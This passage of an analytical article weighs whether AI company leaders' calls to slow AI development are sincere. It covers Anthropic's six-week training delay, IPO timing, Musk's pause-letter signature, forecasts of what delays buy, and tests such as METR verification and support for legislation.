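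OpenAI also sacrificed little by postponing its offering. Altman said the company would wait until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that it was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

Karpf makes the opposite complaint about Amodei, that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Delaying the share sale would have been convincing evidence of worry because it would have been expensive. It would not in itself have made any model safer, and Anthropic's founders kept enough votes to overrule new shareholders. Amodei announced the training delay 11 days after the sale, when the news could no longer affect the price Anthropic received.

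The training delay is the most interesting item in the table because Amodei says no incident or suspected incident led to it. He calls the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group at the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. Anthropic's research continues in the meantime, so the model it starts training in January will presumably benefit from better methods. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low, and his group's earlier scenario ran too fast on some measures. Even ten times the estimate would be less than six weeks.

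Lifland expects more from the waiting period. If Anthropic kept to 14 days while AI was taking over AI research, he estimates that this would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay them by about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively. He considers this helpful but far too little, because he thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years.

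These estimates concern how much the world gains from a delay, not how much Anthropic loses. A company could lose billions by selling its next model six weeks late and still barely slow the arrival of dangerous AI. The loss would be evidence of its leader's sincerity, but it would not make his plan adequate. Anthropic's loss may also have been small, since its shares rose that day.

### Musk's two endorsements

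In March 2023, Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, which called for a six-month pause only on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. He had incorporated xAI in Nevada about two weeks before the letter appeared, but did not announce the company until July.

The pause would have required no sacrifice from xAI, which had no model yet, and would have given Musk six months to catch up with OpenAI. He had been warning about AI for almost a decade by then and may have meant every word, but his signature is not evidence that he did. He would have given something up if he had promised that xAI would not build a model better than GPT-4, the limit in the letter, whatever his rivals did. xAI released its first Grok model in November 2023, within a year of its founding.

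His support for Amodei in 2026 committed him to almost as little. He did not offer a pause of his own in the replies that Berkowitz and Huamani recorded, and Berkowitz points out that Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. Altman at least promised to let evaluators in.

### Whether anything has slowed

METR can now see much of what happens inside Anthropic, but the public evidence for the training delay is Amodei's own statement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished a round of pretraining and moved its computers to later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that lying about something so public would be reckless, because an employee would expose it. The risk of exposure offers some protection against a false claim, although OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in the autumn may have made people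 in the industry more careful about what they tell outsiders.

AI progress showed no sign of slowing by early December. METR reported in November that the length of tasks that models could complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, and Anthropic and OpenAI had updated their best public models by then.

It is too early for these figures to show much, however. At that rate, task lengths would grow about 1.7 times in the 12 weeks after Amodei's first essay. If the doubling time had lengthened to five months, they would still have grown almost 1.5 times, and a handful of new models is too few to distinguish between the two rates. Companies had also done much of the work on the autumn's models before anyone called for a slowdown. A delay in pretraining from November to January could affect only models that come out in 2027.

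### What would tell the readings apart

How the companies respond to bills in Congress will be a good test of their leaders' sincerity. Lotz notes that the balance of power there is about to shift and that calls for restrictions on AI are growing. If Amodei is sincere, Anthropic should support a bill with a real chance of passing, even when it restricts the leading company most. If Anthropic mainly wants to protect its position, it will prefer rules that burden newcomers and open models, and will look for reasons to oppose a limit on the pace of development that lets rivals catch up. If Altman's support was insincere, OpenAI will praise pacing but object to each bill that would require it, as it has done with some earlier bills.

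The companies could act before Congress does. OpenAI and Anthropic could each publish the conditions under which they would slow down and let METR check whether those conditions had been met. Anthropic could sign a contract that prevented it from removing its evaluators after a finding it disliked. It could also extend its 14-day experiment to the 60 or 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and do so when a rival is close behind and the delay would hurt the company.

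The training delay will provide evidence sooner. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the six-week delay if necessary. If METR confirms in January that the company's security and alignment have met a standard set beforehand, outsiders will know the delay had a purpose. If training begins after six weeks without that confirmation, they will have only Amodei's word that the new model was ready for it.
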